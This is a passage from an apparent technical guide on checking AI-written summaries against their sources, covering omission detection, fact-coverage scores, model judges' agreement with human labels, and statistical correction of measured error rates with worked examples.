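Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, measured this difference outside summarisation. They took answer keys, which list every acceptable answer to a question, either added a wrong answer or removed a correct one, and had language models review the keys. The models detected added answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. After subtracting false alarms on unaltered keys, the researchers estimated detection at 30 percentage points for added answers and 9 for missing ones, but the interval for missing answers (−1 to 20) includes zero.

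### Spotting missing lines

An earlier test made the task easier by showing models the original and the shortened copy together. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from 4,302 poems, number sequences and sets of code changes, then asked 14 models to list the missing lines. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged an F1 score of 71.2 out of 100, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 69.6. No model scored above 40 on the code changes.

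Fu and colleagues also tried inserting stray lines instead of removing lines. The three models tested this way scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86 on code, and their scores on omissions were 56.9% lower on average. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, and a page missing only one caveat resembles that harder case.

The proposed explanation is that attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to the others in its input, can pick out words that are present but has nothing to pick out where text is missing. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average, which is consistent with this explanation. Placeholders can't help someone check a summary, however, because anyone who could place them would already have found the omissions.

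Newer models do much better on the literal task. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper about a file format for describing benchmarks, repeated the test with Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers. On code, it scored 45 with the original prompt and 23 with a more generic one. With the original prompt, it found 99.9% of the missing lines of code, but it listed about 13 lines per document when fewer than four were missing. The first run failed on many long prompts, so these scores come from a rerun in smaller batches with checks for lost rows. The leaderboard for the benchmark, *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, lists only the original 14 models.

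Omissions from a summary are harder to find than lines missing from a copy of a file, which an ordinary file-comparison program would find without error. A summary's sentences do not line up with those of the source, so a checker has to compare meanings.

### Listing, weighing and checking the facts

An omission check replaces the open question "Is anything missing?" with questions about particular facts:

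1. List the facts in the source without looking at the summary.
2. Grade how much each fact matters to a stated reader.
3. Test whether the summary states each fact.
4. Combine the results into a score.

The simplest score counts every fact equally:

plain coverage = facts kept / facts listed

The weighted version gives fact i a weight wᵢ, and sets cᵢ to 1 if the summary states the fact and 0 if it doesn't:

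weighted coverage = Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Two summaries of the drug A paper leave out different details. Summary A reads: "In adults aged 65 or over with mild hypertension, drug A lowered systolic pressure by 4.1 mmHg more than placebo over 12 weeks." Summary B replaces "over 12 weeks" with "but the trial was not designed to detect effects on stroke". The table gives invented weights for two readers, a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug and a researcher combining the results of several trials.

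| Fact | Weight for the doctor | Weight for the researcher | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 adults took part | 1 | 3 | Missing | Missing |
| Aged 65 or over | 2 | 2 | Kept | Kept |
| Mild hypertension | 2 | 2 | Kept | Kept |
| 4.1 mmHg more than placebo | 3 | 3 | Kept | Kept |
| 12 weeks | 2 | 2 | Kept | Missing |
| Interval of 0.6 to 7.6 mmHg | 2 | 3 | Missing | Missing |
| Not designed to detect effects on stroke | 3 | 1 | Missing | Kept |

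Each summary keeps four of the seven facts, so plain coverage is 0.57 for both. With the doctor's weights, A scores 9/15, or 0.60, and B scores 10/15, or 0.67. With the researcher's weights, the order reverses, and A scores 9/16, or 0.56, while B scores 8/16, or 0.50.

The third step also needs a rule for facts that the summary includes but states less precisely. In the model's original sentence, "Drug A lowers blood pressure in older adults by about 4 mmHg", a lenient checker would count two of the seven facts as present, and a strict checker would count none.

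### Where the list comes from

The pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in 2004, takes its weights from what people choose to include. Several people summarise the same document, and annotators break their summaries into content units. Different wordings of one fact count as the same unit, such as "Two men were indicted" and "Court indicted two men", an example from *Artemis* (2020). The weight of a unit is the number of human summaries that contain it. For a summary with k units, *A Survey on Neural Network-Based Summarization Methods* (2018) gives the score as

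pyramid score = (w₁ + … + wₖ) / (sum of the k largest weights)

Suppose four doctors summarise the drug A paper. All four include the effect, three include the age, three include the mild hypertension and two include the duration. The interval, the number of participants and the stroke caveat each appear in only one summary. A model's summary that contains the effect, the duration and the number of participants totals 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. The highest possible total for three units is 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, so the model's summary scores 7 / 10 = 0.70.

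A summary that contained only the effect would score a perfect 4/4, because this version of the formula measures how well the writer chose content, regardless of how much they kept. The version in *Automated text summarisation and evidence-based medicine* (2017) divides by the best total possible within the length limit, so a summary that wastes space scores lower.

The pyramid method's bigger problem for measuring source fidelity is that it judges a fact's importance by how many human summaries include it. In the example, three of the four doctors left out the stroke caveat, so a model that also leaves it out loses very little of its score. If people routinely drop caveats, the method will penalize models only lightly for doing the same. The method is also expensive because every document needs several human summaries.

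Later work has tried to make the units cheaper to produce and more consistent. *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (2019) had online workers do the manual work, and *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) describes a 2021 system that extracts approximate units automatically. A 2023 revision defined a unit as information that needs no further splitting. *QAPyramid* (2024) calls that definition ambiguous and uses question-and-answer pairs instead.

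The size of the units changes the score. If the drug A list split "4.1 mmHg more than placebo" into three facts (the fall, its size and the comparison group), the list would have nine facts and summary A would keep six of them. Summary A's plain coverage would rise from 0.57 to 0.67 without any change to the summary.

The length of the list matters even more. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model lists for 27 invented medical consultations. The people who wrote the consultations listed an average of 24 facts that a complete note for each should contain. A model working only from the transcripts recovered 646 of their 650 facts, but its lists averaged 42 facts. A note containing exactly the 24 facts on the human list would score 1.00 against that list and about 0.57 against the model's. The researchers then had a model separate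 background from core facts, which a note must include for a competent clinician not to consider it deficient. Counting only the core facts reduced the averages to between 25 and 33, depending on the source of the consultations.

### What experts notice is missing

Experts can help decide what belongs on a list for scientific papers. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists and engineers questioned a RAG system about papers they had written. They first criticised the answers freely, then reviewed them again with a checklist of error types.

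| Type of omission | Experts who noted it unprompted | Experts who noted it with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Main point missed | 8 | 1 |
| Details lacking | 8 | 1 |
| Definition incomplete | 6 | 1 |
| Whole section ignored | 4 | 1 |
| References incomplete | 2 | 3 |
| Whole paper ignored, when a question covered several | 1 | 2 |
| Key events missing from a timeline | 0 | 1 |

The study separates answers that are correct but incomplete from answers that are incorrect. In one incomplete answer, the system named all four measurements engineers had made of a microphone but left out the frequency and sound pressure used for calibration. The experts considered the description of the microphone's performance misleading without those details. When asked about the main limitations of a modelling approach, the system discussed the amount of computation required but missed exponential growth, the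 source paper's central point.

These experts could see such gaps because they had written the papers. One worried that other readers couldn't tell when an answer had left out an important section. The system used Mixtral 8x7B, an old open model, and passed it at most about 60 retrieved sentences per question, so the search probably caused some omissions. The categories are more likely than the counts to hold for newer systems. The scheme has no separate category for missing caveats, so a fact list based on it should add one.

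### The semantic scaffold

Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving What Matters*, replace numerical weights with two labels, main and supporting. In their method, called the Semantic Scaffold, GPT-4.1 reads the source once and lists its facts, the questions it answers, and the attributes of the people, products and concepts it mentions. Every summary of that source is then scored against the same list. The Fact Preservation Score is

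FPS = (Mₛ / M_c) × (1 − Sₛ / S_c)

where Mₛ and Sₛ are the numbers of main and supporting facts in the summary, and M_c and S_c are the numbers on the list. A matching score for questions uses the same formula.

The second factor lowers the score of a summary that includes supporting detail. Suppose the main facts about drug A are the age, the hypertension, the effect and the stroke caveat, and the other three are supporting. Summary B has all the main facts and no others, so it scores 1. A full copy of the paper would score 0. Adding just the duration and the interval to summary B would cut its score to 1 × (1 − 2/3), or 0.33, although a reader would learn more about the limits of the result from the longer version.

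FPS penalizes detail, which makes sense for very short digests, where Fahimi and colleagues recommend using FPS. For contracts and for medical or financial text, they prefer an entity score, which measures the share of listed attributes that the summary preserves and doesn't penalize detail. The first factor of FPS, the share of main facts kept, is also a better guide to source fidelity than the full formula.

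Fahimi and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow developed these scores because a model judge's overall grades no longer distinguished between summarisers. On 445 contracts, the average hallucination grade rounded to a perfect 1.00 for all eight models tested, while their entity scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. None scored above 0.20 on plain fact coverage, as expected when a summary condenses thousands of words of legal text.

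A wider spread does not prove that the new scores rank summaries correctly, and the study did not test them against readers' preferences. GPT-4.1 made the lists and judged the summaries, and it was also one of the eight models.

Fahimi and colleagues also found that the judge's hallucination grade fell by about five points out of ten when models had to condense several documents into 100 words. They attribute the drop to the judge mistaking omitted details for invented ones, so a low grade from a general judge may not show which kind of error occurred.

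### Planted omissions in clinical notes

Fox and colleagues built the most detailed test of omission checking so far, a benchmark made from medical consultations. AI scribes draft a doctor's note from a recording of the consultation, and a model judge may then check the note against the transcript. To test whether judges detect omissions, the researchers needed notes with exactly one known fault.

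Notes written by clinicians could not serve as the answer key. A model audit of 98 such notes from two public collections found at least one important discrepancy with the transcript in every note, and averages of 7 and 11 in the two collections. The researchers therefore built their own pairs:

1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing a note, and three model critics audited the list.
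2. A model corrected the clinician's note against the transcript and the list, producing a clean note.
3. A single edit removed, added or altered one fact, producing a flawed twin.
4. A panel of models from different developers checked the removals.

The resulting dataset has 500 pairs from 117 simulated or invented consultations. A fact is missing from its proper place in 298 pairs, and added or altered in 202. Removing a fact completely was difficult because notes repeat information, and the panel accepted only 71 of 126 attempts. In many pairs, therefore, part or all of the fact still appears elsewhere in the note. The main results use 495 of the pairs and 112 clean notes.

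The eight judge designs combined three choices: whether the prompt covered faithfulness alone or completeness as well, whether the judge returned a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it judged each note once or eight times. All eight used the same GPT model with reasoning switched off.

Fox and colleagues first measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below its clean twin, counting ties as half, so that guessing would give 0.50. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. A judge in real use has no clean twin for comparison, so they also measured how often each method flagged a note on its own:

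| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Score for faithfulness and completeness, eight votes | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Yes-or-no verdict on both, eight votes | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Yes-or-no verdict, with an instruction to report omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% |
| List the facts, then check each one separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check the facts within one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

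Neither rewording nor voting produced a usable detector, which the researchers define as one that beats chance while flagging no more than 10% of clean notes. Using eight votes instead of one raised the paired score on omissions by an average of 0.036. An automated search for better prompts seemed to help during development, but the gains disappeared on notes the search had not used.

### What listing the facts first recovers

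The first of the two working methods is a pipeline. In the first step, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. The second step grades each fact's importance, and the third checks whether it appears in the note. If a critical fact is missing, the pipeline flags the note and names the fact. The second method is a prompt from the automated search that tells the judge to list the facts and then check them. It became useful only when the researchers let the model reason. They ran it three times on each note and flagged the note if at least two runs scored it below 10.

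Reducing the pipeline's verdicts to a coverage score would discard much of their information. Clean notes had an average coverage of 0.953 and flawed ones 0.929, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the score. On a held-out set of notes, a coverage threshold caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate. Anyone checking a compiled page should also look at which important facts are missing, since a page can score 0.97 and still omit a critical caveat.

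The separate verdicts helped more than the list of facts did. A judge that received the list but still gave one overall score improved from 0.57 to 0.63 on held-out pairs. Giving a separate verdict on each fact raised this to 0.79.

The near-chance results for ordinary judges depend partly on the model and its settings. With reasoning on, a plain completeness judge's score rose from 0.57 to 0.67. A Gemini judge that scored notes for faithfulness and completeness caught about 20% of the flawed notes and flagged less than 4% of the clean ones. In both cases, additions and alterations were still far easier to detect than omissions.

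Both working methods failed on the 57 notes where a restatement of the missing fact survived. The pipeline flagged none of them and the single prompt flagged four. The restatement was usually under a different heading from the missing statement. A wiki page might similarly omit the stroke caveat from its results paragraph but keep it in a closing section. A model that fetches only the results paragraph would then miss the caveat, though someone who reads the whole page would find it. Fox and colleagues suggest scoring coverage section by section but have not yet tested this.

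The pipeline's coverage score reached only 0.66 on additions and alterations, so it needs a support check alongside it.

Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, and they designed the pipeline they recommend. They have released the pairs, prompts and judgements, so others can repeat the comparison. A physician sided with the pipeline on all ten notes where it disagreed with the best ordinary judge, but that physician is one of the paper's authors. No independent clinicians have confirmed that the planted omissions would count as documentation failures.

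The percentages should not be applied to summaries of papers. They changed greatly even on 261 real notes from the researchers' census of deployed scribes, where the pipeline flagged 22.4% of the notes that a panel had cleared and the single prompt flagged 44.2%. A clinical note should also record most of what matters in a consultation, whereas a summary of a paper leaves out most of the paper. The advantage of checking named facts over asking an open question is more likely to apply to papers, because Chen and colleagues found that open questions had the same weakness on non-medical material.

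### Which omissions count as losses

Omission checks have to allow for the fact that every summary leaves something out, and rate-distortion theory sets a limit on how much a short one can keep. In the clinical benchmark, Fox and colleagues extended the pipeline's rule from critical facts to those of secondary importance. The extended rule caught 59.0% of the flawed notes but also flagged 35.7% of the clean ones, because good notes routinely leave such facts out.

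The remedy is to state the reader and the purpose before anyone sees the summary, then grade each fact by its importance to that purpose. A summary for the doctor in the earlier example can leave out the number of participants but should keep the stroke caveat. The researcher combining trials needs the number of participants more. Grading the facts in advance also stops a checker from deciding afterwards that whatever is missing was unimportant.

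A wiki page is harder to grade because its future readers may ask almost anything. A reasonable minimum is to require every qualifier and caveat that limits a claim the page makes. For example, a page that reports drug A's effect needs to include the trial's duration, but could leave it out if it never mentioned the effect.

Graders also need written rules for judging importance. Without them, two successive models from one developer graded 171 possible errors in clinical notes as critical, supporting or peripheral, and their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.18). Of the 52 that one model graded as supporting, the other graded 37 as critical.

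Fox and colleagues then wrote a rubric that takes the grader through four steps:

1. If the error could plausibly change what a clinician does, grade it critical.
2. If it removes a safety net or creates a hidden risk, grade it critical.
3. If it materially weakens the note as a record, grade it supporting.
4. Otherwise, grade it peripheral.

Under the rubric, a grader who is unsure between two grades chooses the lower one. Using it, two models from different developers agreed with a kappa of 0.66 on 683 items. That figure overstates the improvement because both the models and the items had changed. Repeating the original, harder comparison with the rubric gave a kappa of 0.50 to 0.56, still a large gain.

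The models' grades were also close to clinicians'. The physician author graded 20 facts without seeing the models' grades, matching them on 14 and differing by one grade on the other six. A clinician from outside the study graded 12 findings from the census, matching the rubric grades on nine and coming within one grade on the other three.

A difference of one grade can still decide whether a check raises an alarm. The physician also graded ten facts that the pipeline had called critical and reported missing. The physician at first agreed that one of them was critical, then raised that number to six after reviewing the context. The physician considered all ten clinically important, so the pipeline had found real gaps but overstated how serious some were.

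## Testing automatic checks against human judgement

A checker's score means little until someone has compared its verdicts with human ones. To do this, researchers draw a random sample of claims, have people label each one against the source without seeing the checker's verdict, and then run the checker on the same claims.

Suppose people label 200 claims from summaries of drug trials and find that the sources do not support 40 of them:

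| | People: unsupported | People: supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags the claim | 28 | 8 | 36 |
| Checker passes the claim | 12 | 152 | 164 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags, here 28/40 or 0.70. Specificity is the share of supported claims that it passes, here 152/160 or 0.95. Some researchers, including Hobbs and Hinson, treat a supported claim as the positive case, which swaps the two values.

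The checker and the people agree on 180 of the 200 claims, or 90%. That sounds impressive, but a checker that passed everything would agree with them on 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. The checker flags 18% of the claims and the people flag 20%, so Pₑ = 0.18 × 0.20 + 0.82 × 0.80 = 0.692. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692), or 0.68.

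Kappa also depends on how common errors are. If only 2% of the claims were unsupported, the same checker would agree with people 94.5% of the time, but its kappa would fall to 0.32. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student evaluations, therefore also gives a prevalence-adjusted version, 2Pₒ − 1. That version can be misleadingly high when errors are rare, since a checker that passed every claim would score 0.96 at the same 2% error rate. Sensitivity and specificity are more informative than either version, and the corrections described below require them.

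### Agreement with itself, with another model and with people

A checker can be consistent without being right, since one that passed every claim would give the same result on every run. *DeepSurvey* (2026), which tests automatically written literature surveys, therefore reports consistency and agreement with human raters separately. Its automatic judge's scores varied by only about 0.2% between repeated runs. The judge's kappa with human raters was 0.646, close to the 0.696 between the raters.

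Two models that agree may share a mistake, such as accepting "lowers" where the source says "lowered". They can also agree on a ranking but disagree on how many outputs should pass. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge regrade 30 papers written by AI agents, it ranked the agents' developers in the same order as the benchmark's official judge but passed twice as many papers.

The most relevant measure of an automatic check is how well it agrees with people, compared with how well people agree with one another. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts and a model judge rated the same 135 submissions. The judge's kappas with the experts' combined labels were 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84 on three dimensions, all within the range of kappas between pairs of experts.

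The choice of human standard can change the result considerably. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median agreement of 83% between LLM judges and experts across 13 studies. In one of these studies, a judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority only 51%. Matching any one of several experts is an easy test, especially when they disagree.

Published results for summaries of research papers are lower. *Sci-Surf* (2026) used a model to find errors in blog-style digests of papers and compared the model's judgements of overall faithfulness with people's. Kappa was 0.45, which the paper describes as moderate to strong. A detector with that level of agreement may be good enough to compare two summarisers that differ greatly, but its judgement of any one digest is unreliable.

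### Results on human-labelled benchmarks

According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, expert annotators labelled all eleven datasets in this benchmark for support checkers. The best average scores, about 79.5%, conceal large differences between the datasets. These are the results for GauntletScore, Hobbs and Hinson's system:

| Dataset | Kind of text | Sensitivity | Specificity |
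|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News, with summaries of several sentences | 57.9% | 95.0% |
| AggreFact-XSum | News, with one-sentence summaries | 85.0% | 64.9% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Dialogue from interviews | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Dialogue from meetings | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences and their cited pages | 92.7% | 71.2% |
| REVEAL | Steps in models' reasoning | 85.3% | 96.0% |
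| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 69.2% | 85.8% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Claims from a chatbot's answers | 88.9% | 72.9% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to questions written by experts | 59.5% | 60.5% |
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | 88.7% | 89.9% |
| RAGTruth | RAG answers and summaries | 90.8% | 84.9% |

The first four datasets contain only news or dialogue, and none of the eleven consists of summaries of research papers. ExpertQA is the closest to specialist material, and checkers do worst on it. The six systems with the highest published averages score between 59.0% and 60.6% on it, where guessing would give 50%. The benchmark also tests only whether the source supports a claim, so its scores do not reflect the weakness at finding omissions that Fox and colleagues measured.

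Some smaller tests do use scientific text. *RefVerifier* (2026) checks whether the references in a manuscript support the sentences that cite them. On eight real manuscripts, its choice among four labels matched the annotator's 71% of the time. It tended to understate support, choosing "partially supported" for 25 of 118 claims that the annotator considered fully supported.

*Peerify* (2026) tests peer reviewers' claims about a paper against the paper itself. The best language models had a macro-F1 of 0.45 to 0.50, and entailment models never exceeded 0.24. Macro-F1 gives every label equal weight, so a checker cannot do well by always choosing the most common one. One entailment model was right 51% of the time but had a macro-F1 of 0.226. Reviewers' claims are probably harder to check than claims in a summary, because many are about what a paper lacks.

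### Errors in the human labels

Automatic checkers and people sometimes disagree because the people made mistakes. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks: the eleven in LLM-AggreFact, plus SciFact (a scientific dataset) and two others. They ran four language models on the examples and picked out 344 where at least one model disagreed with the human label and three model judges found that model's reasoning sound. Two people then reviewed each of the 344.

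The original label was wrong in 117 cases and debatable in 159, such as when a claim gives "1000" where the source has "1000.3". The model was clearly at fault in only 68. The share of cases where the model was at fault would be higher among all disagreements, because the filter had removed those with visibly poor reasoning. Still, at least 6.7% of the full set had a wrong label and at least 9.1% had no clear answer.

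Correcting the labels and removing the debatable cases changed the ranking of the nine checkers, with MiniCheck falling from second to fifth. A difference of a point or two on such benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that one checker is better than another. Labelling errors alone would also keep a perfect checker from scoring 100%.

Even experts can be unreliable judges of whether a claim is correct. *DeepFact* (Huang, 2026) asked specialists with doctoral-level knowledge to check claims from long AI-written research reports, including some with known answers. Working alone, they got 60.8% of the known claims right. In later rounds, a model that disagreed with a label had to submit evidence, and an expert decided whether to change it. After four rounds, accuracy on the known claims was 90.9%. Rechecking some claims on which the model and the expert agreed would help catch mistakes they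 both made, which this method misses.

### Ratings of whole summaries

Many benchmarks have one human label for each summary, and by the usual definition a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether raters follow that rule or accept summaries that are mostly right. If one of a summary's five sentences gives a wrong number, the rule scores the summary 0, while averaging the sentence scores gives 0.8.

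The benchmarks had no sentence labels, so five open models judged each sentence. For every summary, the researchers took the lowest sentence score, which represents the strict rule, and the average. They then calculated which of the two correlated better with the human labels. The correlations for Qwen3-32B, the largest and most accurate judge, were:

| Benchmark | Strict rule | Average | Judges for which the average did better |
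|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm, which includes scientific papers | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

Mistakes by the judges could produce the same pattern. One false alarm takes the strict score from 1 to 0 but barely changes the average. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this could explain the result only if judges got more than 17.5% of sentences wrong on AggreFact-CNN, or 32.2% on AggreFact-Other. On the other two benchmarks, no error rate below 50% would be enough. They labelled the sentences of 100 summaries by hand and found that every judge's error rate was below the relevant limit. The calculation assumes that a judge's errors are independent and equally likely on good and bad sentences.

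They also reread summaries that people had passed but in which all five judges had flagged something. Of the 78 sentences that all five had flagged, 61 were unfaithful, six were faithful and the rest were unclear. Such summaries made up 2% of those that people had passed in AggreFact-CNN and 40% in AggreFact-Other.

The two benchmarks with the clearest pattern, AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, are the least suitable for studying raters. More than half of the sentences sampled from AggreFact-Other were fragments or otherwise impossible to judge. In HaluEval, the "faithful" summaries are reference summaries published with news articles, and the others are versions that ChatGPT wrote with errors. Its labels therefore don't come from people rating summaries.

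A follow-up on single sentences is more convincing. The researchers took about 10,000 sentences that people had rated in two other datasets and split them into smaller claims. The average again matched the human labels better than the strict rule did, for all five judges on both datasets. All five judges rejected at least one claim in 13.9% of the sentences that people had passed in one dataset and 9.8% in the other.

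A checker that tolerates small errors can match human ratings of whole summaries more closely than a strict checker does. Because a single altered number matters for source fidelity, it is safer to have people label each claim and then calculate the summary's score by a fixed rule.

### Rewording the judge's prompt

The wording of a model judge's instructions can change its verdict. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested five models on 33 combinations of dataset and grading task. For each combination, they gave every model the original prompt and four rewordings by Claude 3 Opus, making 825 conditions in total. One prompt asked whether a response was "understandable", and a variant asked whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". Human reviewers confirmed that the versions described the same task.

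The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Agreement was 0.89 when they repeated an identical prompt five times. Ten human annotators using the reworded instructions reached 0.80. The models averaged 0.40 across tasks in the main results table, although the text also describes a fall to 0.24.

Groundedness, the task of judging whether an answer follows from the evidence, was the closest to a support check and the most stable. Its kappa averaged 0.69 and ranged from 0.55 for GPT-4o to 0.90 for Kimi-K2.5. Open-ended grading from 1 to 10 averaged only 0.28, but this version of kappa counts a 7 and an 8 as a complete disagreement, which makes long scales look especially unstable.

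Rewording the judge's prompt could also change which system ranked higher. In a test of four models' answers to factual questions, 43.3% of rank positions changed between wordings, though none changed in one dialogue test. Yet on the three datasets with public human ratings, the judge's correlation with those ratings differed by at most 0.02 between the original prompt and the best rewording. Rewording seems to affect which items the judge gets wrong more than how many it gets wrong.

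GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 agreed poorly on summarisation (kappa 0.25). Subasic and colleagues argue from this that newer models have the same problem, but agreement between two models does not show how much either model's output changes when someone rewords its prompt.

They recommend using several wordings and accepting a score only if more than half of the wordings produce it. This raised the correlation with human ratings on one dataset to 0.63, compared with 0.54 for a simple average. However, about 41% of cases graded on a scale had no majority score, so part of the gain probably comes from leaving out the hard cases. When they used the average for those cases, the combined method did better than simple averaging on one dataset (0.61 against 0.54) and slightly worse on the other two.

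The measured sensitivity and specificity therefore apply only to one model with one prompt. If the model or prompt changes, the tester can measure them again by running the new version on the claims that people have already labelled, without any new human work.

### Correcting a measured error rate

The share of claims that a checker flags is usually different from the share that are unsupported, because it includes false alarms and misses some errors:

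flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests, for model judges. Suppose the checker in the first table flags 12% of the claims in a new set of summaries. With a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, the estimate is 0.07 / 0.65, or 10.8%. If the specificity were 0.90, the estimate would be 0.02 / 0.60, or 3.3%, which is less than a third as large.

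The estimate is only as good as the labels behind those two numbers. If people labelled u unsupported and s supported claims, and the checker then ran on n new ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[f(1 − f)/n + t² × Se(1 − Se)/u + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/s] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where f is the flagged rate, t the estimated true rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. With the 40 unsupported and 160 supported claims from the first table, and 2,000 new claims, the 95% interval is roughly 5% to 16%. Running the checker on a million claims instead would narrow it by less than half a point on each side. Most of the uncertainty comes from having measured specificity on only 160 claims.

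This becomes a serious problem when losses are rare. In *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts read 1,161 real peer reviews and found invented content in 20 of them, a rate of 1.7%. At a true rate of 2%, the example checker would flag 63 of every 1,000 claims, and 49 of those would be false alarms. A one-point error in its specificity would move the corrected estimate by about 1.5 points, nearly as much as the true rate. If the checker flagged less than 5% of the claims, the corrected estimate would be negative.

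It may then be better to use the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when correction gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone, assuming unlimited machine checks. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, correction is more precise only when the true error rate is between about 6% and 94%. At 0.90, the range is 17% to 83%, and below about 0.85 correction is never more precise. None of the seven judges they tested on a set of chatbot comparisons was accurate enough for correction to help.

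A checker can also bias a comparison of two summarisers if it catches one system's errors better than the other's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity widened that false gap to 33 points. The judge was far worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Someone comparing a wiki with RAG should therefore measure the checker's accuracy on each.

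### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a small set of human labels with a large number of machine verdicts, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The tester runs the checker on everything and has people label a random sample. The difference between human and machine on that sample then corrects the overall rate:

estimate = flagged rate on all claims + (human rate − flagged rate) on the sample

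For example, suppose a checker flags 12% of 2,000 claims. In a random sample of 200 of them, it flags 13%, and people find that 10% are unsupported. The estimated share of unsupported claims is then 12% + (10% − 13%), or 9%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased for any sample size, however bad the checker is, although a bad checker makes it less precise.

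A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the checker counts:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (flagged rate on all claims − flagged rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the checker. The software chooses the value that minimises the variance. For a checker with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, and a true error rate of 10.8%, the best value is about 0.6. With unlimited machine checks, 200 human labels would then be as informative as about 325 labels without a checker. At a true error rate of 2%, they would be as informative as about 233, so the checker helps less when losses are rare.

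In Fiedler's biology example, PPI++ correctly identified the better model but estimated its lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler considers PPI++ the most dependable of the methods tested but still advises caution with any estimate from such a weak judge.

The human sample has to be random. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of prediction-powered inference assume that earlier results did not influence which items people label. A team that reviews only flagged claims breaks this assumption and never sees what the checker missed. The sample also has to come from the summaries under study. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the labelled claims have a different error rate from the rest. Their own formula still works in that case if the checker's sensitivity and specificity are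 the same in both groups.

Because of these problems, Fiedler recommends that a report state whether a rate is raw or corrected, how many human labels it rests on, and which sources of uncertainty its interval covers. The report should also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity with intervals, separately for each system in a comparison. If the judge is weak or uneven, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim rather than searching for the correction that gives the most favourable result. Given the findings on rewording, the report should also include the exact prompt and model version.

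### How many labels an audit needs

For a simple random sample of claims, the number of human labels needed for a given margin of error is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

where p is the expected error rate, e is the margin, and 1.96 is the value for a 95% interval. Estimating an error rate near 10% to within 3 points takes 385 labels.

That number assumes that the claims are independent, which claims from one summary are not. If the model confuses the treatment group with the placebo group, several sentences will be wrong for the same reason. Ten claims from one summary therefore provide less information than one claim from each of ten summaries. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by a design effect:

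design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of claims from each summary and r is the correlation between them. With ten claims per summary and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8:

| Expected error rate | Margin | Labels, one claim per summary | Labels, ten claims per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±5 points | 139 | 388 |
| 10% | ±3 points | 385 | 1,076 |
| 10% | ±2 points | 865 | 2,421 |
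| 2% | ±1 point | 753 | 2,109 |

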